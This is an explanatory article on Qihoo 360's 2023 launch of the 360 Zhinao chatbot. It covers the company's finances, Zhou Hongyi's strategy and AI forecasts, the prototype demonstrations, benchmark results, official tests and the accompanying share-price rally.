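# Qihoo 360's 2023 entry into generative AI and the launch of 360 Zhinao

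## Why 360 entered generative AI and what it planned

360 Zhinao (360智脑) is both a large language model and the chatbot that runs on it, developed by the Chinese internet security company 360 Security Technology Inc. (Qihoo 360, or 360). In February 2023, 360 said it would build a rival to ChatGPT, which the American company OpenAI had released on 30 November 2022. It showed a prototype on 29 March, released version 4.0 for testing on 13 June, and opened the service to the public on 5 September, three weeks after China's new rules for generative AI came into force. Much of the public record comes from 360's own statements and press reports from its events, so its claims need checking against outside figures where they exist.

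### The company before ChatGPT

Zhou Hongyi, 360's chairman, founded the company in Beijing in 2005 with Qi Xiangdong. According to *互联网+安全”双轮驱动，AI赋能降本增效* (2023), a study of the company by the broker Zheshang Securities, 360 gave away its security software, gathered users quickly and then earned money from their traffic. It started with antivirus software and later added a browser and a search engine, which gave it more places to show advertisements. 360 Security Technology's summary of its 2022 annual report (2023) cited market researchers' figures of 475 million average monthly users for its PC security products and 416 million for its PC browser.

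The same summary breaks down where the money came from:

| Business | Revenue in 2022 (billion yuan) | Change on 2021 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Internet advertising and services | 4.71 | −25.3% |
| Smart hardware (cameras, doorbells and the like) | 1.89 | −8.5% |
| Security and other | 1.79 | +29.7% |
| Games and other value-added services | 1.08 | −2.0% |
| Whole company | 9.52 | −12.5% |

360, a security company, earned about half its revenue from advertising, and that revenue was falling fast. It reported a net loss of 2.2 billion yuan for the year. 360 blamed the decline in advertising on new rules for pop-up windows, the privacy law, and government curbs on tutoring, online finance and property companies, which had been buying advertisements. It also wrote that its decline was roughly in line with the industry's. This is hard to reconcile with the industry figure it cited, a 6.4 percent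 fall in Chinese internet advertising, because 360's advertising revenue fell about four times as fast.

### Why a chatbot threatened a search engine

A large language model is a program that learns from a very large body of text to predict the next word. It assigns a probability to each possible next word, picks one, adds it to the text and repeats. In a lecture at Sichuan University, Hu (2025) described the further training that turns such a model into ChatGPT. In supervised learning, the model imitates good answers, and in reinforcement learning, it adjusts to scores from a second model that rates its output. The resulting model answers questions in fluent prose, but its answers can be wrong because the training rewards likely text and includes no step for looking up facts.

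A conventional search engine matches keywords and ranks pages. Xie and Chen (2023), in *依托搜索切入 ChatGPT 赛道*, another Zheshang Securities report on 360, argued that ChatGPT could do better by interpreting a whole question in context and taking follow-up questions. Direct answers also threaten a search engine's revenue, because advertisers pay for places beside search results and a user who already has an answer has less reason to look at the results. Microsoft had already added the technology to its search engine, Bing, and Xie and Chen noted that more than a million people applied to try it within 48 hours. OpenAI did not offer ChatGPT in China, so the more immediate threat to 360 was a Chinese competitor, above all Baidu, the market leader.

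How much 360 had to lose depended on its share of the search market, and estimates of that share varied widely. Press reports in early 2023 called 360 Search the second-largest search engine in China. Chen and Liu (2023), in *类 ChatGPT能力有望跻身国内第一梯队*, a note from the broker Kaiyuan Securities, repeated 360's own claim of a 35 percent market share without explaining how it was calculated. Xie and Chen used February 2023 data from the traffic-measurement firm StatCounter, which put Baidu at 55.8 percent, Bing at 14.6, Sogou at 14.5 and 360 Search fourth at 5.1. Differences in what the two figures count might explain part of the sevenfold gap, but probably not all of it. If StatCounter was roughly right, 360 was a minor player in search and had more to gain than to lose from an upheaval. Xie and Chen recommended the shares on much the same reasoning.

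### The statement of 7 February 2023

360 announced its plans in answers to investors on the Shanghai Stock Exchange's online question platform. According to *Chinese Internet Security Giant 360 Soars on Plan to Launch ChatGPT-Like Bot* (Dou, 2023), the company said its AI research institute had been investing in AI-generated content, such as text or images produced by a model, but that its technology, which it used only internally, was far behind ChatGPT. It planned to launch a demonstration product "as soon as possible". It claimed to have abundant training data and enough money to buy computing power on a large scale, and said it might look for partners to help it catch up. Its shares rose by the daily limit of 10 percent.

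The Council on Foreign Relations' *Tracking the Race to Develop Generative AI Technologies in China* dates the research to 2020 and adds that 360 used its ChatGPT-like programs as productivity tools. Chen and Liu report that 360 considered its technology slightly stronger than "ChatGPT 2". OpenAI never released a product of that name, so 360 presumably meant GPT-2, a model from 2019 that was by then four years old. Three days later, 360 Security Technology's formal notice to shareholders, *股票交易风险提示公告* (2023), more bluntly described the technology as a generation behind ChatGPT.

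Baidu made its own announcement on the same day, with more detail than 360, which gave no product name or date. Reuters reported in *Baidu to finish testing ChatGPT-style project 'Ernie Bot' in March; stocks rally* (2023) that Baidu would finish internal testing of Ernie Bot in March and had introduced a family of language models in 2019. A person familiar with the plan had told Reuters that Baidu would offer the chatbot as a separate application and gradually merge it into search. Alibaba was also testing a chatbot internally, and the online retailer JD was preparing one for business customers.

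Of the two advantages that 360 claimed, money is the better supported. The company held 22.8 billion yuan (about 3.3 billion dollars) in cash at the end of 2022. Xie and Chen put OpenAI's loss for that year at 544 million dollars, so 360 could in principle have covered about six years of such losses. It would have had to draw on its savings, though, because its operations brought in only 557 million yuan of cash in 2022.

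The claim about data is weaker. Xie and Chen listed search queries, clicks, typed input and records of security threats as training material, and noted that GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, had learned from hundreds of billions of words. Millions of search queries help to rank web pages, but a query is usually only a few words long, so it is a poor example of connected prose. The pages a search engine collects are much better material, and Baidu's search engine was larger than 360's. Zhou later more or less conceded the point in an interview with NetEase Technology, *Dialogue with Zhou Hongyi*. He attributed the gap between Chinese models and GPT-4, OpenAI's March 2023 model, mainly to pre-training data and training methods, and said algorithms were not the problem.

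### Building the engine and the aircraft together

Zhou set out the plan in a livestream on 15 March, the day before Baidu released Ernie Bot. Pandaily's *Qihoo 360 Founder Reveals Large Language Model Development Plan* reports Zhou's view that Chinese developers should first identify uses for the technology, and should build products while they are still developing the core model. Zhou compared this to designing the J-10, a Chinese fighter jet whose fuselage, avionics and radar are so complex that their designers cannot wait for a finished engine before they start. Zhou argued that a language model also needs data cleaning, manual labelling, engineering and a route to market, and that a company that waits for the algorithm may miss its chance.

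360 planned different products for each group of customers. Individuals would get a search engine like the new Bing and a personal assistant, while small and medium-sized companies would get online software built on the model. For local governments and large enterprises, 360 planned to combine the model with its security technology and offer private AI services that would index a customer's own material. Zhou also wanted outside help with the model. That month he submitted a proposal as a member of the Chinese People's Political Consultative Conference, a national advisory body. According to Jiemian's *360 Technology boss calls for better commercial-institutional cooperation in tech*, the proposal called for technology companies to work with science institutions and for open-source projects to build large models.

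This order of work has clear advantages. Most products of this kind send text to a model and receive text back, so a developer can often replace the model later without rebuilding everything around it. A company with hundreds of millions of users can also release an early version, see where it fails, and use their corrections in training. 360's search engine could also help make up for a weak model. Zhou told reporters after a product launch on 31 May that search copies knowledge as it stands, whereas a model loses details in digesting it, according to Huanqiu's *360周鸿祎:AI的发展是必然趋势,要充分掌握大模型的核心技术*. 360 was therefore turning its search engine into a knowledge base for checking and correcting the model's answers. Engineers call this technique retrieval. The system fetches current documents and gives them to the model, which also helps with events more recent than the training data.

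Zhou overstated the benefit of retrieval when he said it would let 360 Zhinao avoid false answers, because a search can return inaccurate pages and a model can misread what it finds. Yicai Global's *Chinese Cybersecurity Giant 360 Jumps After Founder Showcases Its Self-Developed ChatGPT-Like Bot* (2023) reported that the 29 March prototype often gave wrong answers. Zhou was more candid about the competition. In May he told the same reporters that 360 Zhinao differed little from other models apart from its selected training data and its link to search, although Baidu also had a search engine.

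The plan carried risks that the aircraft comparison leaves out. People who installed 360's software for virus protection had no reason to prefer its chatbot and could easily download a better one. If 360's search engine answered questions directly, it would also leave less space for the company's own ads, at a time when advertising was already falling and the model was adding to costs. Confident mistakes in front of a mass audience are especially damaging to a security company, because its business depends on trust. By starting from applications, the plan also fit poorly with Zhou's complaint in March that Chinese AI research had been too pragmatic and had therefore missed the chance to build a general model like ChatGPT.

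Zhou told NetEase Technology that a company would fail if it lacked either command of the core technology or real uses for it, and he described 360's strategy as two wings, one for the model and one for products. By August 2024, according to TMTPost's *360宣布将智谱AI等15家大模型内置进360“AI助手* (2024), 360 was integrating models from 15 partners, including Baidu's cloud business, into an assistant across its security software, browser, search engine and hardware. This supports the part of the plan about products and users, but it makes developing its own model look less necessary than Zhou had claimed.

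### Zhou's case for AI, and his warnings

Zhou's public case for the technology went far beyond 360's accounts. At the China Development Forum on 25 March, he called GPT, his shorthand for models like ChatGPT, "a new industrial revolution" that mattered more than the internet or the iPhone (China Banking News, 2023). He compared models to power plants and data to their coal, and predicted that every industry, company and person would have a customised model. He put China two to three years behind GPT-4 and saw no insurmountable technical barrier to catching up.

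Zhou also issued warnings about AI, some of them extreme. Shi's *ChatGPT Could Threaten Mankind in Two or Three Years* (2023) reports that in February he said ChatGPT was likely to develop a self-awareness that would threaten humanity within two or three years. He also said hackers were already using it to write phishing emails and attacks. In March he predicted that consciousness would arrive between GPT-6 and GPT-8. The Future of Life Institute, a group that studies technological risks to humanity, then published an open letter asking developers to pause work on systems more powerful than GPT-4 for six months. Zhou disagreed with it. Jiang's *Qihoo 360 founder says call by tech experts for pause in AI development* quotes him as saying that "no one has a definitive answer" to the security problems AI would bring. Global Times' *AI development ‘should not stop’, as new industrial revolution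 could emerge* (2023) reports that on the same day he said Chinese companies were about two years from GPT-4's level, that it was "too early to worry about the risks", and that the greatest risk to security was a lack of development.

These positions are partly compatible. Zhou told NetEase Technology that a security company cannot protect people from a system it treats as a black box, so it has to build such a system and learn how it works. That is a reasonable reason for 360 to enter the field, and it covers phishing and unreliable answers well enough.

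In February, Zhou said that ChatGPT might threaten humanity within two or three years and that China would have world-leading chatbots in the same period. If both forecasts were right, Chinese developers would reach the dangerous level at about the time the danger arrived, so worry was not premature in March 2023. Zhou seems not to have kept to the first forecast. In a later interview, summarised in uSMART's *人工智能革命才剛剛開始!周鴻禕聊AI*, he called the risk of AI controlling humans very small for now and relatively remote.

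His advice of July 2023 is easier to reconcile with the business plan. At a conference in Beijing, as Shen reports in *Chinese tech entrepreneur says large language models should be ‘kept in a cage’*, he told government bodies and enterprises that the models were still "unreliable" and advised them to keep the models "in a cage", separate from existing operations, and treat them as a "co-pilot". He had said much the same in May, when he ruled out the models for law, education and medicine at their current stage but allowed them for entertainment. This advice concerns where the models should be used, so it is compatible with selling them. Governments and large enterprises were also among the customers 360 had named in March, and a security company is well placed to sell them ways to keep the models separate from their operations.

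## What the model was and what its demonstrations showed

### Four questions on 29 March

Zhou first showed the model in public on 29 March 2023, at a digital security forum. He told the audience that it was a prototype to satisfy their curiosity and that 360 was not launching a product. Yicai Global reported that 360 had not settled on a name, though Zhou mentioned 360 GPT and 360 AI as possibilities. Pandaily's *Qihoo 360 Founder Demonstrates Self-developed AI Language Model* gives the fullest account of the event and covers four exchanges.

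One question was why Zhou, who usually wears red in public, likes the colour. The model gave two answers. The first was that people often mispronounce his name as "Zhou Hongwei" and red helps them remember the right one (the *hong* in his name sounds like the Chinese word for red). Zhou preferred the second, which gave a phonetic abbreviation of his name.

An audience member asked how many goals Lionel Messi had scored for Argentina. The model answered 100, and gave the same answer when Zhou prompted it to try again. The correct total was 102. Zhou compared the model to a child and said 360 would take it back to the lab to improve it.

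Zhou also asked why developers should pause the training of GPT-5. The model replied with that day's news about the Future of Life Institute's open letter, which it attributed to Elon Musk and thousands of technology professionals.

The last question, about office manners, was what it means when a leader asks you to speak for ten more minutes just as a meeting is about to end. The model's first answer was to work out the exact time the meeting would finish. After further attempts, its answer was to follow the leader's instructions, prepare materials carefully, finish tasks promptly and report back. Pandaily counts this as an improvement, but it is still general advice to employees and doesn't address what the leader might have meant.

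Zhou supplied three of the four questions, and the model clearly failed the one from the audience. Four questions are far too few to measure a model's ability, but two of the answers give a fairly good idea of how the system worked.

### How a search can bring in today's news and a wrong total

A language model's parameters, the adjustable numbers that training sets, stay fixed once training ends. Training a large model takes weeks or more, so the parameters of the March prototype could not have contained news from the morning of the demonstration. The text about Musk must have reached the model as part of its input. The obvious route is retrieval, which in its simplest form has four steps:

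1. A program turns the user's question into a search query, such as "Messi goals Argentina".
2. A search engine returns matching pages, ranked by relevance and often by date.
3. The program cuts short passages out of the top pages and places them in the model's input beside the question.
4. The model writes its answer one word at a time, as usual, but each prediction now depends on the passages too.

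Without retrieval, the model computes P(next word | question, answer so far). Retrieval adds passages to the input, so the model computes P(next word | question, passages, answer so far) with the same parameters. None of the four steps checks whether a passage is complete or out of date.

The Messi answer fits this account well. Messi scored his 100th, 101st and 102nd goals for Argentina in a friendly against Curaçao on the evening of 28 March, the morning of 29 March in Beijing. The natural headline was that he had reached 100 goals for his country. If the system fetched such a headline, the model would probably repeat the number 100. A second attempt would tend to find the same pages and give the same answer. A model working only from older training data would more likely have given 98, his total after the World Cup in December 2022, or something lower.

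This explanation is an inference. The model could have guessed a round number. Zhou also chose the question about the pause himself, so 360's staff could have prepared the material for it. Still, 360 had a search engine, Zhou described this use of it two months later, and in its 2023 annual report (三六零, *2023 年年度报告*) the company credited retrieval with making the model's answers much more factual and accurate.

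### From a search test to version 4.0

The first outside users came through 360's search engine, where enterprise users could apply for an internal test on the home page, according to *How 360 and ChatGLM Are Building China's "Microsoft + OpenAI" Large‑Model Duo* from the technology blog Full-Stack Trendsetter. On 26 April Zhou demonstrated the model again, this time in conversations that required it to keep track of earlier questions and answers. World Internet Conference's *360 Group* (2023) calls the model's ability in such conversations "excellent" and mentions praise from the industry, but does not include any of the questions. By then 360 was using the name 360 Zhinao for a set of products built on a model called 360GPT.

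Version 4.0 followed on 13 June. Li reports in Jiemian that the system produced drawings, images and video when staff asked for them. TechNode reports that the model could generate images from text or other images, generate video from text, and process speech. Individuals could apply on 360's website to join a closed beta.

Reports differ on how far 360 had built the model into its other products. Lv (2023), in *China's Latest ChatGPT Rival Is 360 Zhinao 4.0 as AI Firms Catch Up*, wrote that the model was already part of the browser, search engine and security software. Ma (2023), in *360 upped ante in AI large language model*, wrote that this was still to come. According to the annual report, 360 connected the model to its whole product line and opened it to the public in September, which supports Ma's account for general users.

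Zhou spent much of the June event on "digital humans", characters that users can talk to. There were more than 200, including the Monkey King, the ancient strategist Zhuge Liang, and digital employees for marketing and programming. He said older digital humans read from a script, while these could hold a conversation. He also showed a digital twin of himself, which he claimed could reproduce his way of thinking from a private knowledge base. A developer can make such a character by giving a language model a description of a person and some documents to search, so 200 characters don't require 200 models. If 360 worked this way, the twin was another use of retrieval, searching Zhou's own material instead of web pages. Such a twin could imitate his opinions and phrasing, but that falls far short of reproducing how he thinks.

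### Size, training data and the partnership with Zhipu

Li gives the size of the June model as "tens of billions" of parameters, and TechNode gives 100 billion. Part of the confusion comes from the Chinese term 千亿, which means a thousand times a hundred million, or 100 billion. Full-Stack Trendsetter translates it as "trillion", which is ten times too high. The annual report uses 千亿 for 360 Zhinao, and so does a January 2024 company statement, in which Gelonghui (2024) translates the term as "100 billion parameter". The term often denotes an order of magnitude, so it doesn't establish an exact figure.

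Li's lower number may be a translation error, but 360 did work with models in both ranges. The *360Zhinao Technical Report* (2024) mentions reward models, which score another model's answers during training, with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters. It also reports that 360's software could run reinforcement learning on models of up to about 100 billion parameters. 360 probably had a model of roughly 100 billion parameters, but this rests on the company's word, and nobody outside could confirm which model answered a particular user.

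Zhou said in March that 360 had selected 3 million items of training data from a pool of 600 million. He probably meant examples for fine-tuning, the later stage in which a model learns to answer questions, because 3 million items are far too few to train a large model from scratch. At a thousand words each, they would total 3 billion words, while 360 trained its much smaller 2024 model on 3.4 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words).

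The technical report supports this reading. 360's researchers write that in early 2023, when they "just started training 360Zhinao models", they put quantity ahead of quality and added every new batch of examples they could get. The collection passed 10 million question-and-answer pairs and became too large to clean, so in mid-2023 they began cutting it to several hundred thousand. The prototype of 29 March therefore came from an early, rather indiscriminate stage of this work. The account also suggests that 360's earlier research, which the Council on Foreign Relations dated to 2020, had not produced this family of models.

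Beyond that, the technical report is a poor guide to the 2023 system. It describes a model with 7 billion parameters, about a fourteenth of the size 360 claimed for 360 Zhinao, trained on data that the team had since reworked. The model's average score on standard tests ranked third among 15 models of similar size, behind ChatGLM3-6B and InternLM2-7B. That was a good result for a small model in 2024, but 360 ran the tests itself and tested the model without a search engine.

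On 16 May 2023, 360 announced a partnership with Zhipu AI, a Beijing company that grew out of research at Tsinghua University. 360 Yifang Cloud's *360 And Zhipu AI Achieving strategic cooperation*, a notice from a 360 unit, describes a joint model called 360GLM, which would work alongside 360GPT, the model 360 had developed itself. The notice's English is a machine translation that garbles the numbers, but the Chinese text of uSMART's *360與智譜AI宣佈戰略合作,共同研發千億級大語言模型"360GLM"* gives the model's size as 千億級, "on the scale of 100 billion". 360 planned to combine the two models inside its products.

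Zhou compared the arrangement to the one between Microsoft and OpenAI, in which a large company adds engineering, products and customers to a laboratory's research. The comparison is a little awkward for 360 because it implies that the core technology came from Zhipu, which had already built GLM-130B, a Chinese and English model with 130 billion parameters. However, Zhipu's chief executive, Zhang Peng, expected 360 to contribute training data and reinforcement learning as well as users.

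360 seems to have continued developing its own models. The version it submitted for an official test in June was named 360GPT-S2-V8, and the one available to outside developers the following January was 360GPT_S2_V9. These names suggest that 360GPT was the main model behind 360 Zhinao, though 360 may also have made some use of the joint model.

### Did Chinese models catch up in three months?

In February, 360 described its technology as a generation behind ChatGPT. On 25 March, Zhou said Chinese models were two to three years behind GPT-4, and four days later he said 360 needed to close the gap within 24 months. At the June launch, he said Chinese models were "already on a par with GPT-3.5", the model behind the original ChatGPT, and were approaching GPT-4 faster than he had imagined. Li reports the weaker claim that they had caught up with GPT-3.5 "in many aspects", and quotes Zhou as wanting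 to "take back" his earlier statement that they were two years behind.

Some of this change comes from Zhou using a different comparison. In March he described the gap with GPT-4, and in June he claimed equality with an older and weaker model, so the two statements could both be true. He was also talking about Chinese models as a group, which is easy to mistake for a claim about 360 Zhinao.

Test results from the month before gave him limited support. On 11 May, CLUE (2023), a group that tests Chinese language models, published scores from its SuperCLUE benchmark. The highest-scoring Chinese model, iFlytek's SparkDesk, was 13 percentage points behind GPT-3.5 and 23 behind GPT-4. Models were improving quickly, so some could have closed part of that gap by 13 June.

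A more direct test of 360's model came in July. Xu, Li and colleagues (2023), in *SuperCLUE*, gave 11 models, including version 4.0 of 360 Zhinao, 600 open questions in Chinese. Half were opening questions and half were follow-ups. GPT-4 compared each answer with ChatGPT's and chose the better one or declared a tie. The models also took a multiple-choice test. The table gives results for six of them, with the share of open questions on which each beat or tied with ChatGPT:

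| Model | Multiple choice, correct | Opening questions | Follow-ups | All open questions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4 | 70.7% | 94.5% | 94.9% | 94.6% |
| MiniMax | 60.7% | 65.3% | 47.3% | 57.9% |
| Baidu's Ernie Bot | 56.7% | 57.1% | 41.7% | 50.5% |
| ChatGLM-130B (Zhipu and Tsinghua) | 57.2% | 51.2% | 30.1% | 42.5% |
| ChatGLM2-6B (Zhipu and Tsinghua) | 57.7% | 42.3% | 30.7% | 36.5% |
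| 360 Zhinao 4.0 | 56.4% | 28.9% | 18.4% | 23.9% |

Two equally good models would win equally often, and ties count in the tested model's favour, so a model as good as ChatGPT should score at least 50 percent. MiniMax and Ernie Bot did, which made Zhou's claim defensible for the best Chinese models, although they still trailed ChatGPT on the follow-up questions. The claim did not hold for 360 Zhinao, which came eighth of the 11. ChatGPT gave a better answer than 360 Zhinao about three times in four. Even ChatGLM2-6B, with only 6 billion parameters, scored higher than 360 Zhinao, so this test showed no benefit from the 360 model's larger size.

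The results by subject are worse for 360. Its model matched or beat ChatGPT on about 10 percent of knowledge questions and 7 percent of safety questions, with fewer than 60 questions in each group. A search engine should help with knowledge questions, so Xu and colleagues may have used a connection to the model that didn't include search. The safety result is harder to excuse because 360 is a security company.

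GPT-4 may have favoured answers in the style of another OpenAI model. Xu and colleagues compared GPT-4's judgments with human ones and found a correlation of about 0.8. A preference for OpenAI's style would also have counted against MiniMax and Ernie Bot, so it doesn't explain why 360 came so far behind them.

By January 2024, 360's results had improved. Jiang Zhenhui, Li Jiaxin and Miao Xiaoyu of the University of Hong Kong (2024), in *中文语境下的人工智能大语言模型评测*, tested 14 models in Chinese, with people scoring most of the open answers. The newer 360 model came ninth overall with 59.6 points, just ahead of GPT-3.5 with 57.4. It led only because of school and university exam questions, on which it scored 52.8 against 33.2. It was behind GPT-3.5 on general language (67.5 against 73.0) and safety (56.0 against 62.7). It tied for first in two-round conversations, the skill Zhou had demonstrated the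 previous April, but came second to last in open question answering. Given these mixed results, it is reasonable to call the model equal to GPT-3.5, as Zhou had claimed Chinese models in general were seven months earlier.

### The official tests

360 preferred to cite official tests. On 12 June, the day before the launch, 360GPT-S2-V8 became the first Chinese large language model to pass a "trustworthy AIGC" evaluation by the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a research institute under the industry ministry. TechNode's *Qihoo 360s new AI product becomes first in China to pass industry appraisal* (2023) lists ten criteria:

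- writing
- conversation over several turns
- coding
- logic and reasoning
- answering knowledge questions
- reading comprehension
- text classification
- translation
- rewriting
- making images from text

Despite the word "trustworthy", these tests mostly measure whether a model can do a task at all, and none specifically covers resisting misuse or admitting uncertainty. TechNode reports that the model passed but gives no scores, and being first shows only that no other model had passed by that date.

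The second test was a conformity assessment, which checks whether a product meets a written standard. On 22 December 2023, 360 Zhinao became one of the first four models to pass what 360 calls China's first official conformity assessment for large models. According to 360's annual report, the result was announced at a meeting of the national standards committee's AI branch, again without scores. A pass shows that a model met the minimum standard, but it cannot be used to rank the four models or compare them with GPT-3.5.

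An institute under the industry ministry had also made 360 leader of the large-model group in China's national AI standards body. Huanqiu's *《人工智能大模型体验报告2.0》发布* (2023), a promotional article from August, mentions this role and adds that 360 was helping to draft the national standard for testing large models. If the December assessment used that standard, 360 had helped write the criteria that it passed. Its role makes the result less independent than the word "official" suggests, but it isn't evidence of cheating, since companies commonly sit on such bodies because they know the technology.

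The same article claims that 360 Zhinao ranked first among Chinese models in several outside tests, including one whose Chinese name matches SuperCLUE's. It may have led one of SuperCLUE's monthly lists, which in May relied on multiple-choice questions. Xu and colleagues found that seven of the eight Chinese models they tested scored between 55 and 61 percent on multiple-choice questions, so a few correct answers could decide first place. On the open questions in their study, MiniMax scored more than twice as high as 360's model.

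## The share price, the company's warnings and the income from the model

360's shares rose by a third over three days in February 2023, seven weeks before Zhou first showed the prototype in public. At that point, buyers could judge only the company's statement that it would build a model.

### Three days at the limit

The Shanghai Stock Exchange's *Stock Trading Mechanism* gives a daily price limit of 10 percent for companies on the main board, such as 360. The exchange multiplies the previous day's closing price by 1.1 to get the highest permitted price and by 0.9 to get the lowest, and rounds both to the nearest 0.01 yuan. Shares can still trade at the highest price, but anyone willing to pay more has to wait until the next day to bid higher. A strong reaction to one piece of news can therefore take several days to appear in the price.

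Dou reported a close of 8.02 yuan on 7 February, the day of 360's statement. Since that was a limit rise, the previous close must have been 7.29. Two more limit rises followed:

| Day | Previous close × 1.1 | Close (yuan) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 7 February | 7.29 × 1.1 = 8.019 | 8.02 |
| 8 February | 8.02 × 1.1 = 8.822 | 8.82 |
| 9 February | 8.82 × 1.1 = 9.702 | 9.70 |

360 had about 7.15 billion shares, so its market value rose by roughly 17 billion yuan over the three days, nearly twice its 2022 revenue.

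Rises this fast also trigger a disclosure rule. The exchange treats trading as abnormal when a share's closing price moves 20 percent more than the market index, up or down, within three consecutive trading days. A later draft of the exchange's trading rules gives the formula:

Deviation = (last close ÷ close before the period − 1) − (last index value ÷ index value before the period − 1)

360's share price rose by the daily limit on both 7 and 8 February, a combined gain of 21 percent. The company reported a deviation from the index of more than 20 percent, so the index can't have risen by more than about 1 percent over those two days. If it had risen more, two limit rises in a row would not have triggered the rule.

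The company then has to look for an explanation. After a similar rise in November 2024, for example, 360 Security Technology said in a notice that it had checked its own operations and asked its controlling shareholder and Zhou in writing whether they were planning any undisclosed deal, such as a merger or a share issue. Trading continues in the meantime. 360 published its earlier notice of abnormal trading on 9 February 2023, and the shares rose by the limit again that day.

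### The risk notice of 10 February

360 followed on 10 February with the risk notice that put its technology a generation behind ChatGPT. In it, 360 Security Technology also told shareholders that:

- it expected a net loss of about 2.48 billion yuan for 2022;
- its shares stood at 69.85 times annual earnings, against an average of 38.98 for its industry;
- it had not commercialised any of its generative AI, which had had no material effect on revenue or profit;
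- more research and computing power would raise its costs;
- the release date of the demonstration product, and how well it would work, were highly uncertain;
- it might not close the gap with foreign developers, and its research was not unique in China.

The price-earnings ratio made the shares look cheaper than they were. It matches the closing price of 8.82 yuan on 8 February divided by 360's earnings per share for 2021, when the company made a profit of 902 million yuan. By the time of the notice, 360 expected a large loss for 2022, which would leave no earnings on which to base a meaningful ratio.

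The final loss of 2.2 billion yuan was slightly smaller than forecast. *Qihoo 360 makes first loss in five years* (Li, 2023) reports that it was the company's first annual loss since its 2018 listing. 360 attributed about half a billion yuan of the loss to the electric-car maker Hozon and about the same amount to the browser company Opera. Nearly half the loss therefore came from investments that had little to do with search or AI.

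The notice deterred buyers only briefly. By 20 February the price was 11.01 yuan, 14 percent above the close on the 9th. That day, ten days after 360's warning, Chen and Liu kept their "buy" rating, citing the company's strong position in the ChatGPT field.

### A rally across Chinese AI shares

360 was one of many companies whose shares rose on a connection to ChatGPT, and others rose much more. Reuters' *Chinese state media, AI companies warn of risks in ChatGPT stock frenzy* reported that by 8 February, Beijing Haitian Ruisheng had gained 217 percent that year, and Hanwang and CloudWalk as much as 129 and 128 percent. 360 had gained about 35 percent by then.

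Haitian Ruisheng prepares data for companies that train AI models. In a notice on 9 February, it told shareholders that it did not work with OpenAI and had received no income from ChatGPT. Its shares could rise faster than 360's because they trade on the exchange's STAR Market for technology companies, where the daily price limit is 20 percent.

According to Reuters, companies including 360 issued their warnings in response to questions from regulators. On 9 February, the state-backed Securities Times ran a front-page editorial that recalled earlier enthusiasm for 5G, virtual reality and anti-virus clothing, and accused some people of speculating on "fake concepts" to lure others into buying. The American company Alphabet had just lost $100 billion in market value after its ChatGPT rival gave inaccurate information.

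Several Chinese AI shares fell that day, but 360's rose by the limit. Some investors may have thought 360 had a better chance than the others. A simpler explanation is that people who had been willing to pay more than the permitted price on the 7th and 8th were still waiting to buy.

### The price from January to September

The table shows the share price through the public release. The figures marked "about" come from reported percentage changes, and the last column compares each price with the price at the start of the year.

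| Date in 2023 | Event | Close (yuan) | Change since 1 January |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Start of year | | about 6.54 | |
| 6 February | Day before 360's statement | about 7.29 | +11% |
| 9 February | Third limit rise | about 9.70 | +48% |
| 20 February | | 11.01 | +68% |
| 29 March | Prototype shown | about 16.46 | +152% |
| 30 March | Day after the demonstration | 16.85 | +158% |
| 6 April | | 18.97 | +190% |
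| 13 June | Version 4.0 released for testing | about 15.39 | +135% |
| 14 July | Day after China published its AI rules | 12.10 | +85% |
| 6 September | Day after the public release | 11.06 | +69% |

The shares probably peaked that year a little above 18.97 yuan, the price Zheshang Securities recorded for 6 April. Li reports that they plunged early that month when 360 announced a change in its major shareholdings. If the drop came on 6 April, the first trading day after the change, the previous close could have been as high as 21.08 yuan, because the shares can't fall more than 10 percent in a day.

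The share price fell by 42 percent from 6 April to 6 September, to within 0.05 yuan of its level on 20 February. Anyone who bought shares on 20 February and held them until the public release gained almost nothing. Over those months 360 showed a prototype, released version 4.0 and opened the service to everyone.

### Announcements and products

Announcements appear to have moved the share price far more than products did. The shares gained 33 percent in the three days after 360 said it would build a chatbot. Yicai Global reported that on the day after the demonstration they touched the 10 percent limit but closed only 2.4 percent higher. They rose 5.5 percent on the release of version 4.0, but Lv reported that they were down 1.6 percent by noon the next day. They ended flat on the day after the public release (Qian, 2023, *China’s IFlytek, 360 Release AI-Powered LLMs to Public*).

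Investors may have cared about the products despite this pattern, because a share price reflects what people already expect. 360 had promised a demonstration in February, so by late March the price presumably allowed for one. A product that arrives roughly as promised brings little news. The demonstration and the public release also took place the day before the price changes reported for them, so some of the reaction may have come earlier.

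360's announcements and products do not account for most of the 12.43 yuan rise in its share price between the start of the year and 6 April. The price rose by 2.41 yuan, about a fifth of the total, in the three days after the February statement, and by 0.39 yuan the day after the demonstration. More than half of the rise, 6.76 yuan, came between 9 February and 29 March. 360 released no product in those weeks, although Zhou set out his plan on 15 March. OpenAI released GPT-4 and Baidu released Ernie Bot that same week, so general enthusiasm for AI is a plausible cause of much of this gain.

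Sector-wide moves also make it hard to tell how much of a one-day change in 360's share price was due to its own news. Baidu's Hong Kong shares rose by more than 15 percent on 7 February, when both companies announced their plans. In July, *360 Security Rises as China's New AI Rules Outweigh Quarterly Loss Warning* (Wei, 2023) described a surge in AI shares after regulators published the new rules. 360 closed 2.5 percent higher that day, even though it had just warned of a fifth straight quarterly loss. On 6 September, shares of iFlytek, which had opened its own chatbot to the public on the same day as 360, fell by 0.9 percent, and Baidu's fell by 1.6 percent. 360 closed flat, so the release may have helped a little.

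The April change in shareholdings was unrelated to the model. Zhou was to transfer 6.25 percent of the company, worth about 8.5 billion yuan at the 6 April price, to another holder. The prospect of a new holder selling that many shares can push the price down. In a clarification on 6 April, 360 Security Technology published a commitment that Zhou would sell no shares for 12 months from 4 April. The other holder committed to selling none for six months, and no more than 1.25 percent of the company in the six months after that. 360 also denied planning to issue new shares.

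If both kept their word, neither sold any shares before October, so their sales can't explain the fall to 11.06 yuan in September, though fear that they would sell later could explain part of it. According to Li, the rest of the ten largest shareholders had all reduced their stakes since the end of 2022.

### What the model earned

360's business was shrinking while its share price nearly tripled. Its revenue in the first quarter of 2023 fell by 22 percent from a year earlier, to about 2 billion yuan.

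The company first reported income from the model in its half-year results on 30 August. Gelonghui reports that AI services based on 360 Zhinao had brought in nearly 20 million yuan, about 0.4 percent of the total revenue of 4.5 billion. Caixin's *360 Security Technology Inc. Posted 236.3 Million Yuan Net Loss* (2023) gives the loss for the same six months. The period ended more than two months before the public release, so the 20 million yuan is little guide to what the service could earn from a mass audience.

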